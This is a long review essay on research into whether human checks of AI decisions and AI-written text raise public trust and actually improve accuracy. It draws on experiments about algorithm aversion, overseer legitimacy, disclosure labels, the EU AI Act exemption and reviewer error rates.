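Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants on when consumers rely on algorithms. They call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and relies more on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, people saw online advertisements for advice from either an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, 1.6% clicked on the algorithm's advertisement and 1.8% on the human's. For dating advice, 0.5% clicked on the algorithm's and 2.1% on the human's.

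Dating and money differ in many ways besides subjectivity, including the consequences of a mistake. Another of their experiments kept the task the same. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. The stakes and the difficulty of predicting the index were the same for both groups, so the description alone roughly halved reliance.

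The gap almost disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) when participants had first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. People therefore seem to avoid algorithms for subjective tasks because they think machines lack the abilities needed. Making a task seem less subjective also reduces this reluctance. Boston University's summary of the research, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, describes an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice that drew more clicks when it presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner.

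The experiments compared algorithms with humans and had no condition in which a human checked the algorithm. If a validator supplies the intuition that people think the machine lacks, a human check should increase trust in dating advice more than in financial advice. But the same results suggest a company could gain some of that trust without a check, by describing the task or the algorithm differently. The benefit of a check may also have shrunk since 2019, because people who have talked to a chatbot about their feelings may already believe that machines can handle emotional subjects.

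### When more is at stake

Castelo and colleagues treated a task's consequences as a separate influence and found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms when more was at stake. This doesn't show whether a human check restores the lost trust. Ashoori and Weisz varied both the stakes and who made the decision. Participants rated the trustworthiness of the process at 2.4 out of 4 for making meal plans and 2.0 for setting prison sentences, a standardised difference (d) of nearly 0.6. The benefit of having a human decide was small on average, and it consistently depended on whether the AI stated its confidence but not on the stakes.

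The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because with 320 people rating one scenario of each kind, the margin of error on the difference between the human's value in the two scenarios is about ±0.3 in d. Participants' comments also suggest that they disagreed strongly, even though the average was near zero. Some wanted a judge who could show leniency or consider unusual circumstances, while others preferred an AI because they thought a judge's emotions and prejudices would influence the sentence.

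Nguyen varied risk and human control in an online experiment with 120 adults. Participants trusted automated decisions less when the risk was higher and when humans had less control. The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, too few to show whether human control matters more when the risk is high.

Klein and colleagues also ran an experiment on stakes, but it didn't include a human check. The software either emailed an employment contract to the best applicant straight away or invited three applicants to interviews. Perceived risk didn't differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.11). Participants imagined receiving the contract or the invitation themselves, so even the "high-impact" version was good news for them.

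### From potholes to parole

The clearest evidence that validation matters more when the stakes are high comes from Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), a study of government decisions. They recruited 599 Americans through Mechanical Turk, each of whom judged 30 short vignettes. For 294 participants, a computer program made the decisions in the vignettes, and for the other 305, a group of individuals did. The vignettes covered five kinds of decision: which potholes to repair, how to distribute school funding, which neighbourhoods the police should patrol, which health services a patient receives from a public programme, and which prisoners to release on parole.

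Each vignette also gave the share of decisions that a review had found to be wrong, from 10% to 50%, and the source of the data. In the vignettes about a computer program, the organisation notified citizens that a program made the decision, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither. After each vignette, participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

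The notice is the closest condition to AI alone, because the organisation that does nothing also hides the program from citizens. Averaged over all the decisions, a professional overseer raised legitimacy by 11 points compared with a notice. Waldman and Martin also estimated this gain for each decision. In a preliminary survey, 400 people had rated how critical each decision was to someone's life.

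| Decision | How critical people thought it was | Gain in legitimacy from a human overseer, compared with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | −8 | 2 (not significant) |
| School funding | 42 | 9 |
| Police patrols | 42 | 17 |
| Health services | 67 | 13 |
| Parole | 66 | 19 |

Oversight increased the legitimacy of decisions about patrols, health services and parole significantly more than that of decisions about potholes. Waldman and Martin had predicted that it would do less for important decisions. People rated the five kinds of decision about equally legitimate when there was an overseer, but rated the important ones lower when there was only a notice.

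Importance doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. People considered school funding and police patrols equally critical, but an overseer increased the legitimacy of patrols about twice as much as that of school funding. Health services were considered more critical than patrols, but an overseer increased the legitimacy of health services less. Some of these differences could be chance, because the reported test statistics imply a margin of error of about ±9 points on the difference between any two gains. Most of the evidence for an effect of stakes comes from comparing potholes with everything else.

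The overseer raised legitimacy, but not enough to make up for a program that was often wrong. Each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered legitimacy by about 11 points, so adding an overseer helped roughly as much as reducing the error rate from 30% to 20%. Average legitimacy fell from +18 at the lowest error rate in the vignettes, 10%, to −26 at the highest, 50%. Waldman and Martin don't report whether the overseer's effect depended on the error rate.

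The wording may have encouraged participants to see the overseer as a remedy for the mistakes, because the vignettes gave the share of wrong decisions that a review had found before mentioning that the organisation hires a professional. The examples in the study's appendix describe a "privacy professional", whose expertise seems poorly suited to overseeing parole. Nothing indicates that this person looks at individual cases, so the vignettes describe something closer to general supervision than to validation.

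Each participant also saw all three endings many times, which probably enlarged the gain. The same probably happened with the Cologne patients who rated AI both with and without a physician.

### The same overseer at a company

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a companion study by the same two researchers, found no gain from an almost identical overseer. It used the same method and recruitment platform but asked about decisions by companies: which advertisements people see, which songs a music app suggests, whether a platform removes a video, whom a company hires, and whether an insurer pays a claim. Four of its surveys, with about 470 to 520 people each, included a professional who oversees the automated decision. These surveys differed in whether the vignettes also gave the outcome and whether the program had used a dubious factor such as race.

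| What the vignettes included besides the decision | Effect of a human overseer | Effect of a right to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −6.5 | +4.5 |
| Dubious factors | −2.8 | +1.1 |
| Outcome and dubious factors | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Outcome | −0.4 | +8.3 |

Effects are again in points on the scale from −100 to +100, compared with a notice. The overseer had only one significant effect, which was negative, in the first row. The appeal helped significantly in the first and last rows, and mainly when the outcome was bad for the person affected. Martin and Waldman call the overseer result surprising.

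Low stakes could explain part of it, since decisions about advertisements and playlists are closer in importance to fixing potholes than to granting parole. Martin and Waldman don't report the overseer's effect separately for important decisions. But if the overseer raised the legitimacy of hiring and insurance decisions by 15 points, about as much as for the most important government decisions, and the five decisions appeared equally often, it would have had to lower the legitimacy of the other three by about 10 points each for the average to be zero. That would be a large drop, even if people find it pointless or intrusive for a professional to oversee their playlists.

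The alternatives participants saw probably matter too. In the government study, the overseer was the strongest safeguard, and participants compared it with a notice or with nothing. In the company study, they also saw independent audits and a right to appeal to a review board, which could make a professional employed by the company seem less impressive. People may also trust a company's overseer less than a government's because the company profits from the decisions. The two studies can't separate these explanations, but together they show that high stakes alone don't guarantee a gain from oversight. The human's role seems to matter as well. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on hiring, another high-stakes decision, a clear statement that a human decides produced a gain of 29 percentage points among job seekers.

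### Why stakes can't stand in for ambiguity

It is tempting to treat parole as an ambiguous decision and potholes as a clear one, and to conclude that validation matters more in ambiguous cases. But many parole cases are clear, such as a prisoner who has just attacked a guard, and choosing between two equally bad streets is ambiguous even though little depends on it. Stakes and ambiguity also affect the value of a check in different ways. If accuracy is all that matters:

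value of a check = harm from one wrong decision × (errors the human catches − errors the human introduces)

Higher stakes increase the harm from each error. Ambiguity changes the net number of errors that validation prevents, and can make it negative. In the earlier invented example, checking 1,000 ambiguous cases prevented a net 50 errors, or added a net 20 if the validator overruled the AI too often. If each error costs £100, checking saves £5,000 or loses £2,000. If each costs £10,000, it saves £500,000 or loses £200,000. Someone who wants a human to check parole decisions presumably believes that the human helps on the whole, but may not believe this about the cases that would divide a parole board.

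The experiments on stakes therefore provide little evidence about ambiguity. Ashoori and Weisz's two scenarios differ in both stakes and ambiguity, and participants raised concerns about empathy and morality only for the prison sentences. In Waldman and Martin's vignettes, some decisions counted as "incorrect", which implies that every case had a right answer, so the results can't show how people feel about questions with no agreed standard. Comparing the overseer's value at low and high error rates in their data could come closer to testing uncertainty, but a high error rate may only mean that a program is bad at easy cases.

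The experiments on the kind of task are more relevant, but none varied ambiguity alone. Nagtegaal's complex tasks may be technically difficult, or people may disagree about what a good result is, and Université Laval notes that the design didn't separate the two. Disagreement about what counts as good work is a form of ambiguity, but technical difficulty needn't be, since experts can agree on the answer to a hard calculation. In Castelo and colleagues' stock experiment, the description changed which abilities the task seemed to need, but not how hard the index was to predict. Ozanne and colleagues' comparison of clear and ambiguous harassment is more direct evidence because the kind of decision stayed the same.

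Researchers could test both influences in one experiment by asking everyone about parole. Half the participants would read about a prisoner whose record plainly supports release, and half about one who would divide a parole board. The experiment would independently vary whether the decision concerned a week of the sentence or ten years, and whether an AI made it alone or with a human validator. These eight groups wouldn't necessarily require more people than the four-group experiment on ambiguity. That experiment needs 1,400 participants to detect a difference of d = 0.3 between the gains in trust from validation in clear and ambiguous cases. The same number could also show whether the gain differs by 0.3 between low and high stakes, because researchers can average over one feature while they examine the other. Testing whether ambiguity matters more when the stakes are high would take four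 times as many people, or about 5,600, for an effect of the same size.

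## Does a "reviewed by a human" label raise trust in AI-written text?

A label saying that a person controlled or reviewed an AI's text can earn more trust than one saying only that AI wrote it, though the gain is often small. But mentioning AI usually lowers trust compared with not mentioning it, and adding that a person reviewed the text doesn't seem to prevent the loss. Readers of a company page, an advertisement or a news article can't see the review happen, so they have only a few words beside the text to go on. In a 2023 Salesforce survey, 81% of consumers wanted a person to review or validate what AI produces, but people who support review in a survey may not notice it in a byline.

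### A named person in control

Two experiments on company websites compared a human writing with an AI's help to an AI writing under human control. In the first, 243 people in the United States and Britain read the same page about a pair of jeans from an invented clothing company, but the author label varied. They then rated the text's credibility on a seven-point scale.

| Author label | Credibility compared with "Written by Mary Smith" |
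|---|---|
| "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" | −0.45 |
| "Written by Mary Smith supported by Artificial Intelligence" | −0.71 |
| "Generated by Artificial Intelligence controlled by Mary Smith" | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |

In the second experiment, 217 Americans read the vision statement of an invented kitchen or clothing company, with the same four kinds of authorship. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how moral it is for companies to create marketing content with AI. The table shows the loss of credibility, compared with a human author, for readers whose moral rating was low, average or high.

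| Moral rating of companies' AI use | AI alone | Human supported by AI | AI controlled by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | −1.38 | −0.92 | Not significant |
| 5.0 | −0.81 | −0.62 | Not significant |
| 6.4 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Each extra point on the moral scale reduced the penalty for AI alone by 0.43 points, so readers with few moral objections hardly penalised it. The penalty for a human supported by AI also looks smaller among these readers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

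In the second experiment, readers found text more credible when a human controlled the AI than when AI supported a human, even though they thought the controlling human had done less of the work. On a scale from 1 (all AI) to 9 (all human), they put the human's share at 3.4 when the human controlled the AI and 4.4 when AI supported the human. Readers gave the controlling human about as much final responsibility for the text as a human who wrote alone.

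The researchers explain this with compensatory control theory, arguing that because readers can't verify a company's text themselves, they look for someone else who is in charge of it. The ordinary meaning of the words may also matter. In interviews before the first experiment, seven business managers took "control" to mean a final check that the content was true, and "support" to mean help with grammar and phrasing. Readers may have interpreted "support" less favorably, since it could mean anything from correcting commas to drafting the whole page. Neither experiment tested whether a greater sense of control caused the higher credibility ratings, so both explanations remain possible.

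Two limitations weaken the evidence that human validation raises credibility. With about 60 people per label in the first experiment and 54 in the second, the margin of error on the difference between two labels is more than a third of a standard deviation. The experiments could therefore have failed to detect that a controlled AI was noticeably less credible than a human. The researchers also compared every label with the human author, not with AI alone.

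The reported statistics allow a rough estimate of how much the controller adds to AI alone. If the uncertainty was similar for each label, the p-value of 0.21 in the first experiment implies that the controlled AI scored 0.2 to 0.3 points below the human author. AI alone scored 0.45 below, so Mary Smith's control added around 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. In the second experiment, among readers with average moral views, the controlled AI probably scored less than 0.4 points below the human author, while AI alone scored 0.81 below. The controller therefore seems to have added at least 0.4 points, but that analysis excluded people who couldn't correctly say who had written the text, and ordinary visitors to a website often don't read the author label.

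The labels also named a person who could be embarrassed by a mistake, as in "Controlled by Mary Smith." The experiments didn't compare these labels with ones that name no one, such as "reviewed by our team."

Sixteen online experiments on creative writing, run in the United States between March 2023 and June 2024, support the finding that readers rate text labeled "supported by AI" no higher than text labeled as written by AI. In one, 1,572 people read a prize-winning short story by a human. Some were told that a participant in an earlier study had written it, some that an AI had, and some that a participant had written it using an AI. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered the story's appeal by 0.393 points and the joint label by 0.390. With more than 500 people per label, human involvement could have raised the story's appeal slightly, but not by much. However, the joint label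 described a person using AI to write, not a person checking what AI had written.

### Professionals with the last word

*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) tested accurate labels. ChatGPT-4 and ten professional writers from a large consulting firm wrote short advertisements for five products, such as an air fryer and an electric bike, and messages for five campaigns, such as one for washing hands. Some texts were written by professionals alone and some by ChatGPT-4 alone. For the others, either professionals could edit a ChatGPT-4 draft or use it for inspiration, or ChatGPT-4 worked from a professional's draft.

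Each of 1,203 participants rated texts produced in only one of these ways. When they weren't told the source, they were more satisfied with texts on which the AI made the final decisions. On a seven-point scale, ChatGPT-4 alone averaged 5.29, while professionals who worked from its drafts averaged 4.95, about the same as professionals working alone (4.93). Letting a human make the final decisions therefore made these texts slightly less appealing, although satisfaction with an advertisement doesn't measure whether its claims are true.

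Other participants knew exactly how each text had been produced. The table shows how much this changed their ratings of the same texts.

| How the text was produced | Change in satisfaction | p |
|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | +0.09 | 0.003 |
| Professional with an AI draft | −0.004 | 0.91 |
| AI alone | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| AI with a professional's draft | +0.08 | 0.12 |

Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour human work but aren't averse to AI. The evidence that only the human label helps is thin, because satisfaction rose almost as much for the AI that had a professional's draft (0.08, against 0.09 for the human label), and the two estimates differed mainly in precision. A clearer sign of favouritism is that people said they would pay about 20% more for a professional's text when they knew its source, though the payments were hypothetical.

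The closest comparison to validation is between text that an AI drafted and a professional finalised, and text that an AI wrote alone. Knowing the source shifted satisfaction by about 0.05 points in favour of the professional's text, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so a large benefit from that label is unlikely. Similarly, in the digital medical advice experiments by Reis, Reis and Kunde, a doctor's revision of the AI's answers did not make readers find them more reliable. In both cases, people could judge the text for themselves.

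### Why a review doesn't undo the admission

Writers and companies often don't have to mention AI at all, so the alternative to the label is often to say nothing. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclose their use of AI lose trust, however they frame the disclosure. Their university's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using it.

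Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures, including that the writer had used AI only for proofreading and that a human had reviewed the AI's output, but trust still fell each time. Ober gives no figure for the human-review wording, so it may have reduced the loss of trust without eliminating it. This result is compatible with the company website experiments, because people can trust human-reviewed AI text less than text that doesn't mention AI, but more than unchecked AI text.

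Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people see the use of AI as less legitimate. In a follow-up paper, Schilke (2026) argues that disclosure conflicts with widely shared expectations that humans will do the work. If so, a human review doesn't address the objection that a human didn't do the work. A student who thinks a professor should read her essay may not care that the professor checked the AI's comments on it. Few people expect the same personal effort from whoever describes a pair of jeans, which might be why "controlled by Mary Smith" did relatively well on the company page. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found an "AI penalty" both for communication created entirely by AI and for communication that people wrote with its help.

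Not disclosing AI use is also risky, because trust fell furthest when a third party exposed it. Whether a review label is better than silence therefore depends partly on how likely readers are to find out.

### News

News readers seem to want journalists to do the work, not only to oversee it. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre in Oxford, surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September 2026. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports how many were very or somewhat comfortable with news produced in different ways:

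| Who makes the news | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 12% |
| AI with some human oversight | 19% |
| Mostly a journalist, with some help from AI | 45% |
| A journalist alone | 67% |

Oversight narrows the 55-percentage-point gap between AI alone and a journalist alone by 7 points, or about an eighth. Having a journalist do most of the work narrows it by 33 points, or 60%. *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (Santamato, 2026) reports that comfort with AI-made news has barely changed since 2024 and that the public expects AI to make news less trustworthy.

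This is the opposite of the pattern on the company websites, where AI under human control did better than a human supported by AI. The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Website readers judged a text with one label beside it, while survey respondents considered production methods in general and could easily rank them by how much the human did. The wording also differed, and "some" oversight suggests less human involvement than control by a named person. People may also care more about who gathers the news than about who describes a product such as jeans.

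Small changes in the question can shift the answers as much as adding human oversight did. When the survey asked about particular formats produced mostly by AI under human supervision, 27% were comfortable with breaking news and live updates, 26% with reporting, and 22% with commentary and opinion. All three exceed the 19% who were comfortable with AI news under human oversight in general. The seven-point gain is therefore good evidence that oversight doesn't make most people comfortable, but it doesn't measure precisely how much oversight helps.

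Readers may also doubt that the check takes place. According to Reporterzy.info's *Journalism in the age of AI*, only 25% of British respondents to the previous year's survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), believed that journalists verify AI-generated content. Someone who distrusts a newsroom has little reason to be reassured when it says its editors checked the text. ECO reports that in 2026, 58% of people who trust the news were comfortable with journalists using some AI, compared with 31% of those who don't.

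A label can tell readers little about how well a human checked the text, as one article about the 2026 survey shows. The Media Copilot, a website about AI in journalism, published *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026) under the byline of an AI writer called The Copilot, and named the journalist Romy Abu-Fadel as its editor. A note at the end says the site's editors "carefully edited" the AI's draft. Yet the published text still says that "the supplied source" doesn't address whether labelling changes how comfortable audiences feel, which reads like an AI's remark about the material it was given. The rest of the article may be accurate, but a reader who notices that sentence might trust the next such label less.

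Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 24% of respondents had seen a label on AI-made content in the previous week, but few experiments have compared a "reviewed by an editor" label on a news article with a plain AI label. *AI disclosure dilemma*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes two experiments in which disclosing that AI had written the news reduced trust. Wölker and Powell (2018) found that readers considered sports and finance reports credited to both a human and an algorithm as credible as reports credited to a human. Those reports follow a standard pattern and mostly consist of figures, so the result may not extend to investigations or disputed political stories.

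### Reviewed text and the EU's exemption

In the European Union, publishers may not have to disclose their use of AI if a human has reviewed the text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

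The company pages and advertisements in these experiments would mostly fall outside this duty, because a description of jeans doesn't inform the public on a matter of public interest. The duty mainly affects news. A newspaper that publishes an AI-drafted report on a local election must disclose the AI, unless an editor reviews the draft and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it. In that case, the paper doesn't have to mention the AI or the review. The exemption covers only text, so the paper would still have to disclose a deepfake (a realistic but false image) used to illustrate the report, even if an editor had approved it.

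The rule gives publishers a reason to review AI text, since disclosing AI use tends to reduce trust. It also reflects the long-standing role of responsible editors in protecting the public from errors in articles, whoever drafted them. But it doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. A careful fact-check and a hurried reading could look the same from outside, and readers wouldn't know there had been AI text to check.

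Many readers would probably have wanted to know that AI was used. In the second company website experiment, participants agreed that they wanted to know about the use of AI (5.3 out of 7) and that companies should have to disclose it (5.2). The participants were Americans answering questions about companies, so this is only indirect evidence about European news readers. The Reuters Institute's figures are more relevant, and most respondents there weren't comfortable with AI-made news even when humans oversaw it. For readers who want to avoid such news, the exemption removes the label from the texts that are hardest to recognise, because an editor has presumably taken out the obvious signs of AI.

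Publishers can still label reviewed articles voluntarily, and readers who care can look for outlets that promise to do so. Experiments on disclosure suggest that these outlets may lose some trust to competitors that don't label their articles. But those competitors risk losing more if someone reveals that AI drafted their articles, because readers may feel deceived even if the law required no label.

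## Is the extra trust deserved?

The extra trust is only partly deserved. Checking makes an AI's output more accurate if the reviewer can tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. When the AI is better at the task than the reviewer, checking usually makes the results worse. Reviewers seem more useful when they correct AI-written drafts, although they miss many errors there too. They can also offer reasons and a chance to object, but only if they have enough time and authority.

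### When a check improves accuracy

Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share f of its correct outputs. Then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first part counts the correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer fixes. The review adds (1 − a)c and costs af, so it helps only if:

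c / f > a / (1 − a)

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to get wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to make a correct answer wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, the threshold is 1.5 times.

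Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of an AI's errors but makes 5% of its correct answers wrong. If the AI was right 60% of the time, the review raises accuracy to 69%. If it was right 90% of the time, the review lowers accuracy to 88.5%. The review improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time.

Review may therefore help most in ambiguous cases, where an AI makes more mistakes. But this assumes that the reviewer judges ambiguous cases as well as clear ones. A reviewer who is as unsure as the AI may defer to it or overrule it more or less at random.

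| AI's accuracy | Reviewer | Errors corrected (c) | Correct answers spoiled (f) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Confident | 30% | 5% | 88.5% |
| 60% | Equally confident | 30% | 5% | 69% |
| 60% | Unsure, mostly defers | 5% | 1% | 61.4% |
| 60% | Unsure, overrules freely | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The gain almost or entirely disappears in the last two rows, but a patient who reads "reviewed by a doctor" can't tell these reviewers from the one who adds 9 points. When a question has no agreed answer, a is undefined, so nobody can say whether a check made the output more accurate.

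Reviewers also correct fewer errors if they tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who work with language models, this overlap determines whether a second reader improves safety. A doctor who is right 80% of the time may be right much less often when the AI is wrong, because the same misleading symptoms can fool both.

If an AI can identify its own doubtful cases, an organisation may do best to have people check only those. Suppose 80% of cases are clear and 20% ambiguous, the AI is right on 90% of the clear cases and 60% of the ambiguous ones, and the reviewer is the confident one from the table. Checking everything raises overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while checking only the ambiguous cases raises it by 1.8. But the experiments on government decisions and bank loans suggest that selective checking does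 little to increase people's trust, so they may trust this arrangement less even though it is more accurate.

### Reviewers who see a wrong answer

An experiment on mammograms, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives rough values for c and f. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

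| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Implied accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The AI suggestions were 70% accurate in the last 40 cases. At that accuracy, review by the first two groups would have made an AI's results worse, while review by the most experienced radiologists would have improved them by about one percentage point. If the AI had been right more than 72% of the time, even the most experienced radiologists would have made its results worse.

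Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up the radiologists' confidence and then supplied unusually many errors, so reviewers in ordinary practice may defer less. But in mammogram ratings, two neighbouring categories often both look reasonable, and even the best readers rated fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. It also describes a simulated study in which 223 healthcare professionals made less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

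Other evidence suggests that people defer too little when a task is hard. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people made decisions with and without a diagnostic aid. They did worse with the aid than an optimal user would have, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. People may still rely on an aid more when a task is hard, but by less than they should if the aid is better at the task than they are. An unsure reviewer can then accept the AI's mistakes and also reject many of its correct answers.

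### Teams against the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a validator does. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (a version of Cohen's d that corrects for small samples). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

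The average combines two opposite results. The human-AI combination did better than either alone when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Organisations often adopt an AI because it outperforms their staff, which puts them in the second situation.

One experiment in the meta-analysis used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To do better than the AI alone on either task, people had to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct one of its errors as to spoil one of its correct answers. They did this with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

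The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found almost the same pattern. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and a second AI checked another 30 and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With a sample of only 30, up to about 10% of the papers could still contain such mistakes.

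Only 54 of the 451 experiments in this analysis tested the AI alone. The others can show that AI helps people, but not that people help the AI. Trust studies that omit the AI-alone condition have the same gap. Comparing a team with the human or the AI, whichever did better alone, also makes the benchmark slightly too high, because chance affects which one scores higher. This probably explains only part of the shortfall.

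People usually trust a human working alone most, a human working with an AI less, and an AI alone least. In tasks where the AI outperforms the human, accuracy tends to run in the opposite order. There, people are mistaken, at least about accuracy, when they trust validated AI output more than unchecked output, or a human working alone more than a human working with an AI.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it, and so roughly 14 points above those who could use it. The physicians with access consulted the model as they liked instead of reviewing a finished diagnosis, so validators might have done better. Models have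 also improved a great deal since then, which makes it harder for a reviewer to add anything.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* finds the same problem in baggage screening, face matching and sports betting. Drawing on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal performance, it suggests that reviewers underestimate the AI even when they know its accuracy. *The effect of known decision support reliability* supports this explanation. Participants consistently followed an aid's suggestions only if they were told it was 100% reliable, and those told 80% or 90% made worse decisions than the aid. The In-Mind article also suggests that reviewers feel a need to contribute something, especially when they are legally responsible for the result. This is a problem for anyone who values a reviewer's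 responsibility, because the same responsibility may push reviewers to change answers they should have left alone.

### More willing, less accurate

Sele and Chugunova measured how willing people were to use an algorithm and how accurate the results were. Participants predicted how American students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 292 participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation they received unchanged, and 184 could adjust it. Being able to adjust the recommendation made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm and raised their confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100. But the average error also rose, from 17.4 to 18.0 points (p = 0.04).

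The participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't simply approving them. But they changed the worst recommendations less often and by smaller amounts. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points, and 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 points for the worst quarter and 11.3 for the rest.

A likely reason is that participants had only the same nine facts about each student as the algorithm. If a student did far better or worse than those facts suggest, neither could have predicted it from the profile. A doctor who can examine the patient is more likely to notice that an AI is wrong. The participants were also mostly students, and they never learned how accurate their predictions had been. The average error was only about 3% larger with monitoring, so the experiment is better evidence that monitoring failed to help than that it did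 serious harm.

A check that reduces accuracy somewhat can still do good if it persuades people to use a better system. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, or 88.5% after review, and a doctor working without it is right 80% of the time. A patient who would refuse the unchecked AI but accepts the reviewed one is 8.5 points more likely to get the right answer. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants gained this way from being able to adjust the forecasting model. Sele and Chugunova's participants could not, because they were choosing between equally accurate sources. The same reassurance could persuade people to accept a system that is worse than the doctor.

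### Checking drafts

Reviewing a written draft differs from reviewing a diagnosis, because a reviewer will usually leave the content of a sound draft alone. Reviewers therefore probably spoil only a small share of correct drafts, and even a poor reviewer can improve the average draft.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

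If 95% of real drafts were sound and physicians corrected a third of the faulty ones, their review would still improve the drafts overall, provided that they spoiled fewer than about 2% of the sound ones. If they spoiled none, the share of faulty replies would fall from 5% to 3.3%. Patients would have reason to trust the reviewed replies a little more, but most of the errors would remain.

Other reviewers have done better. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found one that described procedures nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who worked with that draft deleted them, and the least experienced did not. A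 garbled word or an invented procedure is probably easier to notice than plausible but wrong advice.

Low error rates also make checking harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented details and 3.45% contained omissions. Errors this rare can let a reviewer's attention slip, but they still add up over many patients. The paper also describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who cited nonexistent cases nor the trial court that relied on them had caught the error.

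Reviewers also differ in how much they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI note-taking, in which 41% said they correct nearly all the notes and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. Some of the second group may have better software or simpler consultations, but others may be checking less carefully. A patient who hears that a doctor approved the notes can't know how carefully that doctor checked them.

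### The warning about nominal reviewers

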